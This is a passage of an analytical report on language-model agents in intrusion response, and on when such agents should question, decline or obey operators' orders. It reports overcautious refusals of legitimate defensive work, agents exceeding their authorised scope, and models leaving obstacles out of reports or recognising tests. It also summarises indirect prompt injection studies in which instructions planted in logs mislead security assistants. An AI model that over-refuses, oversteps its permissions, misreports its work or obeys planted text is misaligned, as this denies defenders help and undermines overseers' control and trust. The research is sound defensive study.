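Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, found the same limit in a similar system. Their model can request only a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and fixed code checks the details. In a test with 54 alerts, the model requested 41 actions, all of which waited for a person's approval. The code would have rejected one request because it identified the process to stop in the wrong way. In another scenario, the intruder was using a valid account. The model requested four blocks on the intruder's address but did not request disabling the account. The code would have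 let these valid requests through, and an intruder with a stolen password could then log in again from another address.

Koutidis and colleagues count both cases as contained because the model could not go beyond the permitted list. The list did limit the damage the agent could do, but the intruder would still have the account. Fixed code limits an agent's actions well, but to judge whether an instruction makes sense, the agent still has to compare it with the evidence and sometimes ask about it.

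### Text that is not an order

A defensive agent also has to know which text counts as an order, because much of what it reads comes partly from intruders. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that the sender of a request chooses some of its words, and an accurate log copies them exactly. An intruder can therefore put a sentence that looks like an instruction into the log. A language model receives both logs and orders as text, so it may obey the sentence. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

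The agent should accept orders only through the channel where it confirms the operator's identity. Text in a log, an email or a file can be evidence about the intrusion, but it has no authority, however official it sounds. This rule is harder to apply when the analyst forwards an email from a software supplier and adds "do what this says". He has given an order, but he did not write its content and may not have read all of it. The agent should work out exactly what actions the email calls for and show them to him before it acts.

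Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested planted instructions against a language model acting as a security analyst's assistant. They gave GPT-4o mini artificial log records, with instructions planted in the records of attacks, and asked it to classify the records, summarise them or recommend a response. They counted a planted instruction as successful if, for example, the model called an attack harmless, left it out of a summary or advised doing nothing.

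With no defence, the planted text succeeded 26.6 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers labelled the log fields and told the model to treat them as untrusted data, the rate fell to 17.3 per cent. Their strongest defence also restricted the model to a few fixed answers, and the rate fell to 11.8 per cent. Summarising was the most vulnerable task, at 38 per cent without a defence and 16 per cent with the strongest one. If a summary leaves out an attack, an analyst who reads it instead of the logs has no sign that anything is missing.

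Pandey and Bhujang used one older model that could not carry out commands, so their percentages do not apply directly to current agents. Newer models have done better in other settings. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic commissioned a test in July 2026 with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against its newest models with the automated check turned on, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check.

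Even a low success rate can be dangerous, because an intruder can try again with every request that reaches the log. If each attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, an intruder who made 200 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The company should therefore also limit what a misled agent can do, as the manifest in PocketAgents does.

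An intruder can also mislead an agent without planting an instruction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which false records led agents to compromise the computer systems they managed. Cleaning the records before the agents read them blocked these attacks without harming normal performance. Before a drastic step such as blocking a subnet, a defensive agent should also look for the same event in a source the intruder is unlikely to control. For example, if a server's log shows a large transfer to another country, the firewall should also have a record of it.

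## How well do language-model agents notice faulty instructions?

The check on the order to block the finance subnet works only if the agent notices what is wrong with the order, such as its conflict with the payroll run. Programmers can write fixed rules for a few such conflicts, but a language-model agent has to find most of them on its own.

To handle faulty instructions, an agent has to notice that something is missing or wrong, ask a question that would bring out the missing fact, and use the answer. It also has to avoid questioning sound instructions.

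Most experiments on agents report only the share of tasks finished correctly, which doesn't distinguish between these abilities. One agent might fail because it never notices that the company has two file servers. Another might ask which server the analyst means and then isolate the wrong one. A third might question so many clear orders that it runs out of time. All three could have the same score, although each needs a different fix. An agent that guessed the right server by luck would also score as well as one that asked.

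### An early result from software repair

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured several of these abilities separately. They took 500 real reports of software faults, each detailed enough for a programmer to fix the fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite them as short summaries without most of the error messages and code. GPT-4o also played the user, answering questions only from the full report.

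The models almost never asked questions without explicit prompting. When the researchers required them to ask, the answers helped a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent.

To test noticing, the researchers gave each agent either a full report or a summary. They also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions.

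| Model and encouragement | Summaries it failed to question | Full reports it questioned needlessly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, weak | 44% | 8% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 18% | 3% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 9% | 24% | 84% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, moderate | 9% | 95% | 47% |

Qwen 3 Coder and Llama were almost equally accurate, but an analyst would find them very different to work with because Qwen never asked questions and Llama nearly always did. Encouraging agents to ask questions did not reliably work. DeepSeek-V2 failed to question 31 per cent of the summaries under the weakest prompt and 94 per cent under the strongest.

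The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Sonnet 4 averaged four questions per task, and Qwen averaged six. Qwen also had trouble using the answers. It would ask which files to change, then search the code for those files even after being told.

The summaries were much shorter than the full reports, so their gaps should have been fairly easy to notice. An order such as "disable the accountant's account" looks complete until the agent finds that the intruder also has the backup account.

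### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this harder kind of noticing. They took 300 tasks, half in software repair and half in writing database queries, and put three to five gaps into each. Missing facts made up 42 per cent of the gaps, ambiguities 36 per cent and contradictions 22 per cent. Most became apparent only as the agent explored the code or the database. Llama 3.3 70B was given the answers and returned one only if the agent's question addressed a gap. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question".

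The table shows the results for database tasks. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
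| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

In software repair, no model asked about more than 37 per cent of the gaps, and the best model solved only 9.4 per cent of the tasks.

The drop in success overstates how often the models miss gaps, because an agent had to resolve every gap to finish a task. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61 per cent chance of asking about each gap, it would ask about all four gaps in a typical task only 14 per cent of the time. The share of gaps it asked about is a better measure of how likely it is to notice the fault in an order that has only one.

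Claude Opus 4.6 found most of these gaps by exploring its environment. When Trinh and colleagues gave it only the task description and the ability to ask questions, it asked about 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it could also explore. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both statements were often in the description. An agent that checks only the wording of an order might therefore notice that the analyst wants the payroll server both isolated and available, but it would miss the backup account.

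Agents that noticed a problem did not always ask about it. In 45 per cent of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attributed to poor alignment with the task, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports a similar problem in 19,371 runs with eight models, in which the researchers placed obstacles that only outside help could remove. In nearly every run that needed help, the agent had gathered enough evidence to show this, but 34 per cent still continued until they had used up their budget. A tool for requesting help cut this to 6.7 per cent. The requests usually named the obstacle but often left out what the agent had already done and checked. During an intrusion, an analyst who receives such a request might not know whether the agent has already disabled a backup account.

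Training can improve these abilities. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, giving it 0.3 points for each relevant question, deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding points for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also helped it with software repair. On the points for single questions alone, asking raises the expected score whenever a question has more than a 25 per cent chance of being relevant, whatever the stakes.

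### Vague targets and unstated rules

The instructions in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are the closest to the analyst's order to take "the file server" off the network. The 69 tasks came from the daily operation of software and servers, such as restarting a service or withdrawing a faulty release. Each instruction had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action and named the target, and in whether a mistake would affect a small test system or a shared one. The agents worked without approval prompts, and nobody answered their questions. Fixed code then checked what had changed.

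The five combinations of model and agent software acted on the wrong object or went further than necessary in 27 to 46 per cent of all runs. Many runs ended without any action, and the share rises to 56 to 68 per cent when only runs in which the agent acted are counted. Vague targets caused the most harm, because the agents picked a plausible object and went ahead. Only 9 per cent of actions were safe with the vaguest references, compared with 68 per cent when the instruction named the exact target.

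The possible damage made almost no difference to how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the damage would be contained and 64.0 per cent when it could spread. Under the ask-or-obey rule, the gap should have been larger, because an agent should question an order more readily as the loss from a mistake grows.

DeepSeek-V4 asked a question in only 1.7 per cent of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38 or 45 per cent, depending on the software around it. The software made a larger difference for Codex-5.1-mini, which asked in 31.8 per cent of runs with OpenAI's own Codex program and 10.5 per cent with OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex prompts more questions because it has a built-in tool for asking, but did not test this. A company should test the complete agent it plans to use, since results for the model alone may be misleading.

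These were mostly small, inexpensive models. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. They combined five models with four agent programs and ran them 20,160 times on 48 office and computing tasks. In different versions of each task, they removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the rules about what the agent was allowed to do. Again, nobody answered the agents' questions.

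| What the agent was told | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| No clear goal given | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context left out | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules left out | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row is a harsh score, because the agents had never seen the rules they broke. But they also rarely asked whether any rules applied. The fault would be hard to spot from the results, since the agents finished as many tasks as before. For example, if an analyst forgets to say that the payment server must stay connected, an agent could block the finance subnet and report complete success.

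The scores also penalised agents for asking questions, because an agent that stopped to ask received no answer and usually left the task unfinished. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result when it had all the information. The success rate then rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when there was no clear goal, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when the rules were missing.

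The estimate also changed which agent program looked best. NullClaw, which asked questions in 27 per cent of runs on incomplete tasks, went from 2.3 points behind Codex to 6.4 points ahead. The estimate assumes that every answer would supply all the missing information, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

### How long an answer stays useful

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* studied timing using 84 incomplete tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a collection of long tasks with details removed. Instead of waiting for the agents to ask, the researchers supplied the missing information at set points, from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through the expected number of actions.

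On the shortest tasks, information about the goal was valuable only near the start. Agents that received it 10 per cent of the way through solved 78 per cent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, nearly as many as agents that had it from the beginning. The figure fell to 50 per cent when the information came 30 per cent of the way through, and to 39 per cent when it came 70 per cent of the way through, about the same as for agents that never received it. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly.

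The study also claims that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but in its own results, an answer 90 per cent of the way through software tasks with a missing rule still raised success from 56 to 68 per cent. Some groups were small, with as few as five combinations of task and model.

In a separate test of 300 sessions, the agents could ask a simulated user who knew the missing facts. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through and Claude halfway through, which is too late for most questions about goals. An agent would make the same mistake if it reset half the passwords before asking the analyst about payroll.

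### Can an agent read the incident?

An agent can recognise that an order names the wrong server only if it knows which server the intruder is on. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, a test of how well language models work out such facts. It has 25 incidents with 229 questions, taken from training platforms for junior analysts. The evidence includes network recordings, copies of computer memory, malicious files and phishing emails. A second part contains 135 alerts, 80 of them false.

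The agent works on one question at a time. It plans a step, runs a command with an ordinary security tool and summarises the output, then repeats the cycle until it answers, gives up or runs out of turns. Jajodia and colleagues reworded questions that gave too much away. For example, instead of asking which address had scanned the network, they asked whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, where it came from.

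Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 11 models, answering an average of 82 per cent of the questions in each incident, but it got every answer right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81 per cent and fully solved five, although it treated some of the work as a policy violation until the researchers added a prompt to override its restrictions. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 7 per cent and solved none. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

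Sorting alerts was much easier. GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one set and 34 of 35 in another. But to judge an order, the agent has to know which accounts and machines are involved, as well as whether the alert is real.

The best models failed mainly because one mistake led to others. For example, an agent that could not extract a malicious file from a network recording also got later questions about that file wrong. In the stolen-password case, an agent that missed the login by the backup account would accept the analyst's claim that the intruder had only the accountant's password. Other common errors were badly formed commands and shallow investigation. Weaker models sometimes blamed the address that had sent the most traffic, while stronger ones looked for the pattern of a scan.

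Newer models failed less often, but their failures were harder to notice. GPT-4o failed on 45 per cent of the questions and gave up in more than half of those cases, which would at least warn an analyst. GPT-5 failed on only 19 per cent, but about three quarters of its failures were wrong answers.

An agent that interprets incidents fairly well can still be poor at judging whether an order is wrong. Suppose an analyst gives 1,000 orders to isolate one of two file servers, and 50 name the wrong one. An agent identifies the right server 82 per cent of the time and questions every order that disagrees with its own conclusion. It will question 41 of the wrong orders, but also 171 of the 950 right ones. About four in five of its questions will be false alarms, and the analyst may learn to ignore them. If the agent were right 97 per cent of the time, it would question about 49 wrong orders and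 29 right ones.

SIABench does not measure this directly, and 82 per cent is only a convenient figure taken from its results. The calculation also assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of the analyst's. If both rely on the same misleading alert, the agent will question fewer of the wrong orders.

### What may not carry over from coding

Neither these studies nor the cyber-defence experiments described earlier give a defensive agent a faulty order during an intrusion.

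Some findings from coding probably do carry over. An agent that guesses which server to restart will probably also guess which server to isolate, and the software around the model should still affect how often it asks. Other findings depend on conditions that an intrusion would change:

- Waiting did little harm in the coding tasks. Claude Sonnet's habit of searching before it asks spares the user some questions, but during an intrusion the search could use up the time in which an answer would help.
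- The simulated users had the right information and answered at once. An analyst may be away, mistaken or unaware of the missing fact.
- The instructions were mostly incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. They did not test clear orders that were wrong because of outdated information or bad timing.
- A coding agent can often discover a wrong guess by running the program, and then try again. A defensive agent that wipes a server cannot recover the contents of its memory.
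- The researchers chose how many instructions were faulty. If most real orders are sound, needless questions will matter more than these success rates suggest.

### An experiment with faulty orders

Researchers could test a defensive agent on a practice network with a live attacker. They would save the network's state just before an order arrives, then run the incident twice from that point, once with a sound order and once with a faulty version of it.

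| Sound order | Faulty version | What the agent has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| "Isolate the accounts file server." | "Isolate the engineering file server." | The logs show the intruder on the accounts server |
| "Copy the second server's memory, then wipe the server." | "Wipe the second server." | Nobody has copied the memory |
| "Disable the accountant's account and the backup account." | "Disable the accountant's account, the only one the intruder has." | The intruder has also used the backup account |

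A scripted operator would answer the agent's questions after 30 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes, or not at all, while the attacker kept working. Some answers would be wrong. The trials would compare the agent with one that obeys every order and one that questions every order. Later trials could replace the scripted operator with real analysts.

In extra runs, the researchers could ask the agent, just before the order arrives, which machines and accounts the intruder controls. The answer would show whether the agent had misread the incident or had understood it and failed to compare the order with the evidence. These runs should be kept separate from the main ones because the question might prompt the agent to check the order.

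A trial should record how many faulty orders the agent caught before they did harm, how many sound orders it delayed and for how long, and how many answers it ignored. The trial should also record the machines lost to the attacker and the work lost because of the defence. If an agent caught 60 of 100 faulty orders, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, so a small trial could detect only large differences.

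A hypothetical example shows why the counts should stay separate. Agent A catches 90 per cent of faulty orders but delays 60 per cent of sound ones. Agent B catches 60 per cent and delays 4 per cent. In a test with equal numbers of faulty and sound orders, A handles 65 per cent correctly and B handles 78 per cent, so B looks better.

Whether A or B is better depends on how often the company's operators make mistakes. As in the earlier file-server example, suppose that a wrong isolation costs 200, a question costs 7 and every answer is right. If 5 per cent of 1,000 orders are faulty, the total cost is 5,305 with A and 4,476 with B. If 10 per cent are faulty, it is 6,410 with A and 8,672 with B, so the company should choose A.

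## When should the agent refuse, and who has the final say?

The comparison between agents A and B assumes that the analyst's answer settles any doubt about the order. But he will sometimes confirm an order the agent still has reason to think is wrong. Suppose he tells it to isolate the engineering file server. The agent shows him logs that place the intruder on the accounts server and asks which one he means. He says he means the engineering server and tells the agent to isolate it now.

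An agent can respond to a doubtful order in four ways, which leave the analyst with very different amounts of control.

| Response | What the agent does | What the analyst can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Requests a fact or a decision before it acts | Answer, or tell it to go ahead |
| Warn | States the problem, then carries out the order | Withdraw the order |
| Decline | Leaves the order undone and tells him so | Do it himself, or go to someone else |
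| Act against the order | Reconnects the engineering server after he has isolated it, for example | Discover what happened and try to undo it |

The case for checking orders justifies asking the operator about an order, warning of a problem and sometimes declining. It does not justify acting against an order, because an agent needs much stronger evidence to replace an order than to doubt it. In the earlier calculation, logs that contradicted the order raised the probability that it was wrong to only 0.34. An agent that overrode every such order would therefore override about two sound orders for each wrong one.

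The analyst's reply should also change the agent's estimate. Suppose that, after seeing the logs, he confirms 10% of wrong orders and 95% of right ones. His confirmation then lowers the probability of a mistake from 0.34 to about 0.05. If he is so tired that he confirms everything, the agent learns nothing from his reply and the probability stays at 0.34. Even then, the agent would do better to consult a second person than to overrule the analyst.

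A needless warning delays the analyst by a few seconds, and a needless refusal makes him do the job by hand. A needless override keeps doing damage until somebody notices it, and the analyst then has to counteract his own software as well as the intruder. An intruder who forges logs could gain time by making the agent refuse an order, but could steer the company's defences if the agent were able to override the analyst. The strongest formal argument for disobedience depends on the agent having a correct model of the operator, which nobody can count on during an intrusion.

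Refusing an order gives the intruder more time to work. Intrusion response therefore needs narrower grounds for refusal than Hermans's concern for other users. The agent could refuse when it cannot confirm who gave the order, when that person lacks the authority to give it, or when the order would take the agent outside its authorised scope. A hospital might add orders that endanger patients, such as cutting off the network that carries readings from bedside monitors. If the agent refuses such an order and the staff unplug the network themselves, the agent should not reconnect it.

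An agent that declines an order has to say so at once. If it carries out half of the order and reports success, it has in effect acted against the order, and the analyst will plan his next step believing that all of it was done.

### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

Language-model agents already decline some legitimate orders because developers train the models to refuse requests that could help an attacker, and a defender's request can sound much the same. These refusals have little to do with mistakes by the operator. In March 2026, Campbell, Kale and colleagues reported in *Defensive Refusal Bias* how often such refusals occurred across 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend working systems against professional attackers.

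Each exchange was one prompt and one response from a 2024 model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 per cent. The rates also varied with what the students wanted and how they worded their requests.

| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
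| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |

Students who wrote that they were on the defending team, or otherwise indicated that they had permission, were refused almost twice as often as those who did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often claim to be security researchers. But students may have explained themselves mainly when a request looked dangerous, in which case the request itself could account for the refusals.

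To separate these explanations, the researchers reran the prompts without the statements of authorisation. The refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent, which suggests that the statements caused some of the refusals. The size of the effect is less certain, because models can answer differently on a second attempt and Campbell and colleagues do not report rerunning the original wording for comparison. In their published example, the student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, which shows how hard it can be to tell defence from attack.

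The highest reported rate, 50 per cent for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation, deserves little weight because the published percentages imply that it is based on only about ten prompts.

The method used to count refusals does not reliably separate them from warnings. A program counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a set list. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", so a full and useful answer about a suspicious file could count as a refusal. This may have inflated the refusal rate, especially for malware analysis.

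Three of the researchers read 200 responses to check the program's accuracy. The program classed 50 per cent as refusals and the researchers classed 35 per cent, so Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds. However, the sample was not typical, because the program had flagged only 12.2 per cent of the full set. Judging by the sample, about 35 per cent of the responses it flagged were not refusals, and about 5 per cent of those it did not flag were. At the same error rates, the mistakes across all 2,390 responses would nearly cancel, and the overall rate would stay close to 12 per cent. The rates for individual tasks are much less reliable.

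Avoiding words like "exploit" might not help defenders much in getting past refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A program given a numerical summary of a whole prompt's meaning rated a refused prompt as more likely to be refused than an answered one 83 per cent of the time. A program given only the presence of attack vocabulary and authorisation did so 57 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

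A student can reword a prompt after a refusal, but the data include only the first response. Campbell and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent cannot reword a prompt and may fail silently, reporting a task complete while a machine remains exposed. They did not test any agents, and their argument is too strong, because developers can program the software around a model to try again, switch to another model or alert the analyst.

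### Access for verified defenders

These models are now old, but newer ones still refuse some legitimate work, as GPT-5 did in SIABench. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that security partners had complained of refusals by earlier GPT models. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol with stricter limits on cybersecurity requests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits restrict some legitimate research and make both models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks. This evidence doesn't show how often a defender would encounter such refusals.

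A model has good reason to give little weight to a typed claim of authorisation, since an intruder can type the same words. Developers have therefore begun to verify customers instead. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a verification programme that started in February of that year. Defenders who pass its checks get fewer automatic refusals, but may use this access only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. The Decoder describes three levels of access to GPT-5.5: the public model, a version with relaxed filters for defensive work, and a specialised model for authorised attack testing. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which CyberScoop calls a similar effort, offers an unreleased model to large technology companies.

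Verified defenders still face limits. OpenAI's later programme, Daybreak, has one level for defenders, Blue, and another for authorised attack testing, Red. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that some researchers think the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

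A developer's verification of a customer also doesn't establish which employees may authorise which actions. OpenAI may know that a customer is a genuine security team, but it cannot know whether the analyst on night duty may stop the payroll run. An intruder who takes over the agent's account also gains its verified status. For its newest specialised model, OpenAI by default accepts automated requests only from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. That should stop someone who uses a stolen access key from elsewhere, but not someone already inside the company's network.

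The developer therefore has a say in the response that the analyst cannot overrule during an incident. A company can prepare by testing its agent on typical orders, such as copying suspicious software from a server for analysis, and keeping a script or a trained person ready for any tasks the model refuses. The company should repeat the test whenever the model changes. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries for GPT-6.2 after the models proved easier to talk out of their restrictions.

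### Agents that exceed their authorised scope

Fewer refusals are of little use if the agent does things nobody authorised. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

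Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at finishing difficult work and showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before completing a task. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

A defensive agent would face this trade-off often. Suppose the analyst tells it to disable the backup account, and the system rejects the command because the agent lacks permission. A persistent agent might find an administrator's password in a log and use that. The intruder would lose the account, but the agent, like the intruder, would have used a password it had no right to use. An agent that gave up would leave the account open. The better course is to report the obstacle immediately and request the missing permission from someone who can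 grant it.

OpenAI said that the shelved model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had moved in the other direction, staying within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A company therefore cannot assume that the next version of a model will stay within its limits at least as well as the last. The concern extends beyond OpenAI, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that test versions of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's technology had accessed outside platforms.

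On 5 November, OpenAI announced a specialised security model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. International Business Times reports that it exceeded its scope in 0.07 per cent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, when neither was given special safety instructions. At these rates, a company's agent carrying out 200 tasks a day would exceed its scope about 11 times a day with the older model and about once a week with the newer one.

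That is a large improvement, but the figures are OpenAI's own and concern a model built to find software flaws rather than respond to intrusions. OpenAI had already cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Even one breach a week could be serious if it involved wiping the wrong server.

According to the passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra, released later in November, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of this kind but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may be a less reliable guide to its behaviour in use. A defensive agent that leaves out obstacles might report that it had isolated a server without mentioning that a second network connection was still open. The company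 can guard against this by having separate software try to reach the server.

Training a model to refuse fewer legitimate requests does not teach it to respect scope. A request's meaning can make it sound like an attack, but scope depends on which machine the agent touches and who gave permission. The same agent could refuse to analyse malware on the company's own server and then log in to a supplier's server without permission. Credentials that work only on the permitted machines would block that login even if the agent attempted it.

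### Dividing authority before an incident

To set those permissions, the company has to decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone. Heckman and Wobbrock (1999) argued in *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* that an agent should never be the ultimate authority for a crucial decision. They borrowed the philosopher Jim Moor's distinction between clear and fuzzy standards, and would leave agents only decisions with clear standards. A clear standard needs only objective facts, as in shutting off the power above a certain speed, while a fuzzy standard also needs a justification, as in buying a fabric if it will look attractive.

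A defensive agent can be given a clear standard, such as "block an account for 15 minutes if it logs in from two countries within an hour", or a fuzzy one, such as "isolate a server if the business can spare it". The clear rule will sometimes be wrong, such as when an employee's traffic passes through a foreign relay, but people can predict and correct what it does. Language models can now make plausible judgements under fuzzy standards, something Heckman and Wobbrock thought agents could not do. The main reason to keep those decisions with people is now that they know things the agent does not and have to answer for the result.

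Bradshaw, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) make a similar case for human-agent teams in *Sol*. They describe a system that lets analysts and agents in network operations centres investigate attacks together. They give people a "privileged position" because people generally know more about how a task fits into the wider situation, while agents cope better with the volume and speed of events. For example, an agent might label suspicious connections as they appear, and an analyst might use the labels to decide what to investigate next and set up new agents to look for it.

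In Sol, separate policy software governs what the agents may do and makes them respond immediately to human redirection. Another layer can enforce policy on actions as small as opening a single network connection. The analyst therefore keeps control whether or not the agent agrees, which is especially useful with a language model that might misread or ignore a written rule. Bradshaw and colleagues present this as a design and report no trial in which agents had a reason to resist redirection.

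New policies in Sol take effect at once, so an intruder with an analyst's password could widen the agent's permissions just as quickly. The company should therefore require a second approver for changes to the rules as well as for drastic actions. For the company in the stolen-password case, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs, copy a server's memory | The agent | It proceeds |
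| Block new connections to a server for 15 minutes | The agent, which informs the analyst | It renews the block once and phones the duty manager |
| Isolate a file server | The analyst | It keeps the short block and asks the next named person |
| Wipe a server, reset all passwords, change these rules | The analyst and the head of IT | It leaves everything as it is, apart from temporary blocks |
| Enter a machine outside the company | Nobody, through this agent | It declines |

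Heckman and Wobbrock wanted people to keep oversight of agents even if this made the agents slower. The fastest intruders move on in under a minute, so a company cannot accept that delay at every step. In the second row of the table, people instead oversee the agent by writing the rule beforehand and reviewing how the agent used it afterwards.

A request for approval should go to one named person, with a named backup. Bradshaw and colleagues were developing "collective obligations", which make a group of agents responsible for a task without fixing in advance which member does it. This works well for agents, because another can take over if one machine fails, but if five analysts receive the same approval request, each may assume that someone else will answer.

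Heckman and Wobbrock proposed a timeout after which a mobile agent that had lost contact with its user would destroy itself. In an intrusion, an attacker could exploit this to destroy a defensive agent by cutting its connection. The agent could instead fall back to the first two rows of the table until contact returns.

They also wanted users to be able to recall an agent at any time. Any analyst on duty should be able to stop a defensive agent from taking new actions, without having to argue with it. Stopping the agent should leave existing blocks in place, and removing them should require separate approval. Otherwise, an intruder with one analyst's password could halt the agent and reopen the network with a single command.

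Under these rules, the agent records its warning and obeys the analyst who insists on isolating the engineering server, because he has the authority to isolate a file server and has seen the evidence. It can also put a short block on the accounts server unless he has forbidden that. If he had ordered it to wipe the engineering server, the agent would have declined until the head of IT agreed. It would have been applying a limit set by the people who wrote the rules, rather than overruling him on its own judgement.

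### Liability when an intruder alters a command

Rules about who may give an order do not help if someone changes the order on its way to the agent. Heckman and Wobbrock imagine a simple agent that tidies files on a Unix computer and accepts typed commands. An intruder intercepts a command to delete one kind of file and changes it to delete everything. The agent refuses. The intruder then installs a program that also deletes everything but has the harmless name "save", and the agent runs the command and the user loses his files.

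The agent caught the first attack because the command looked dangerous, and missed the second because it had no information about what the new program would do. A digital signature on each command would reveal a change made in transit. To stop the second attack, the agent would also have to check that a program's contents match an approved copy before running it.

The intruder is responsible for the damage but may be impossible to find, so the user also considers suing the company that made the agent. Heckman and Wobbrock describe general principles of US law as of 1999 and warn that the states differ. To prove negligence, the injured party must show that the designer failed to use reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the designer could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm.

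One common test of reasonable care weighs the probability and severity of an injury against the burden of preventing it. The ask-or-obey rule, *p* × *L* > *D*, has the same form. In the file-server example, when the logs contradicted the order, obeying had an expected loss of 69, compared with a loss of 7 for asking and taking an interim action. A designer who had left out that check would struggle to show reasonable care, although a court would not have such exact figures.

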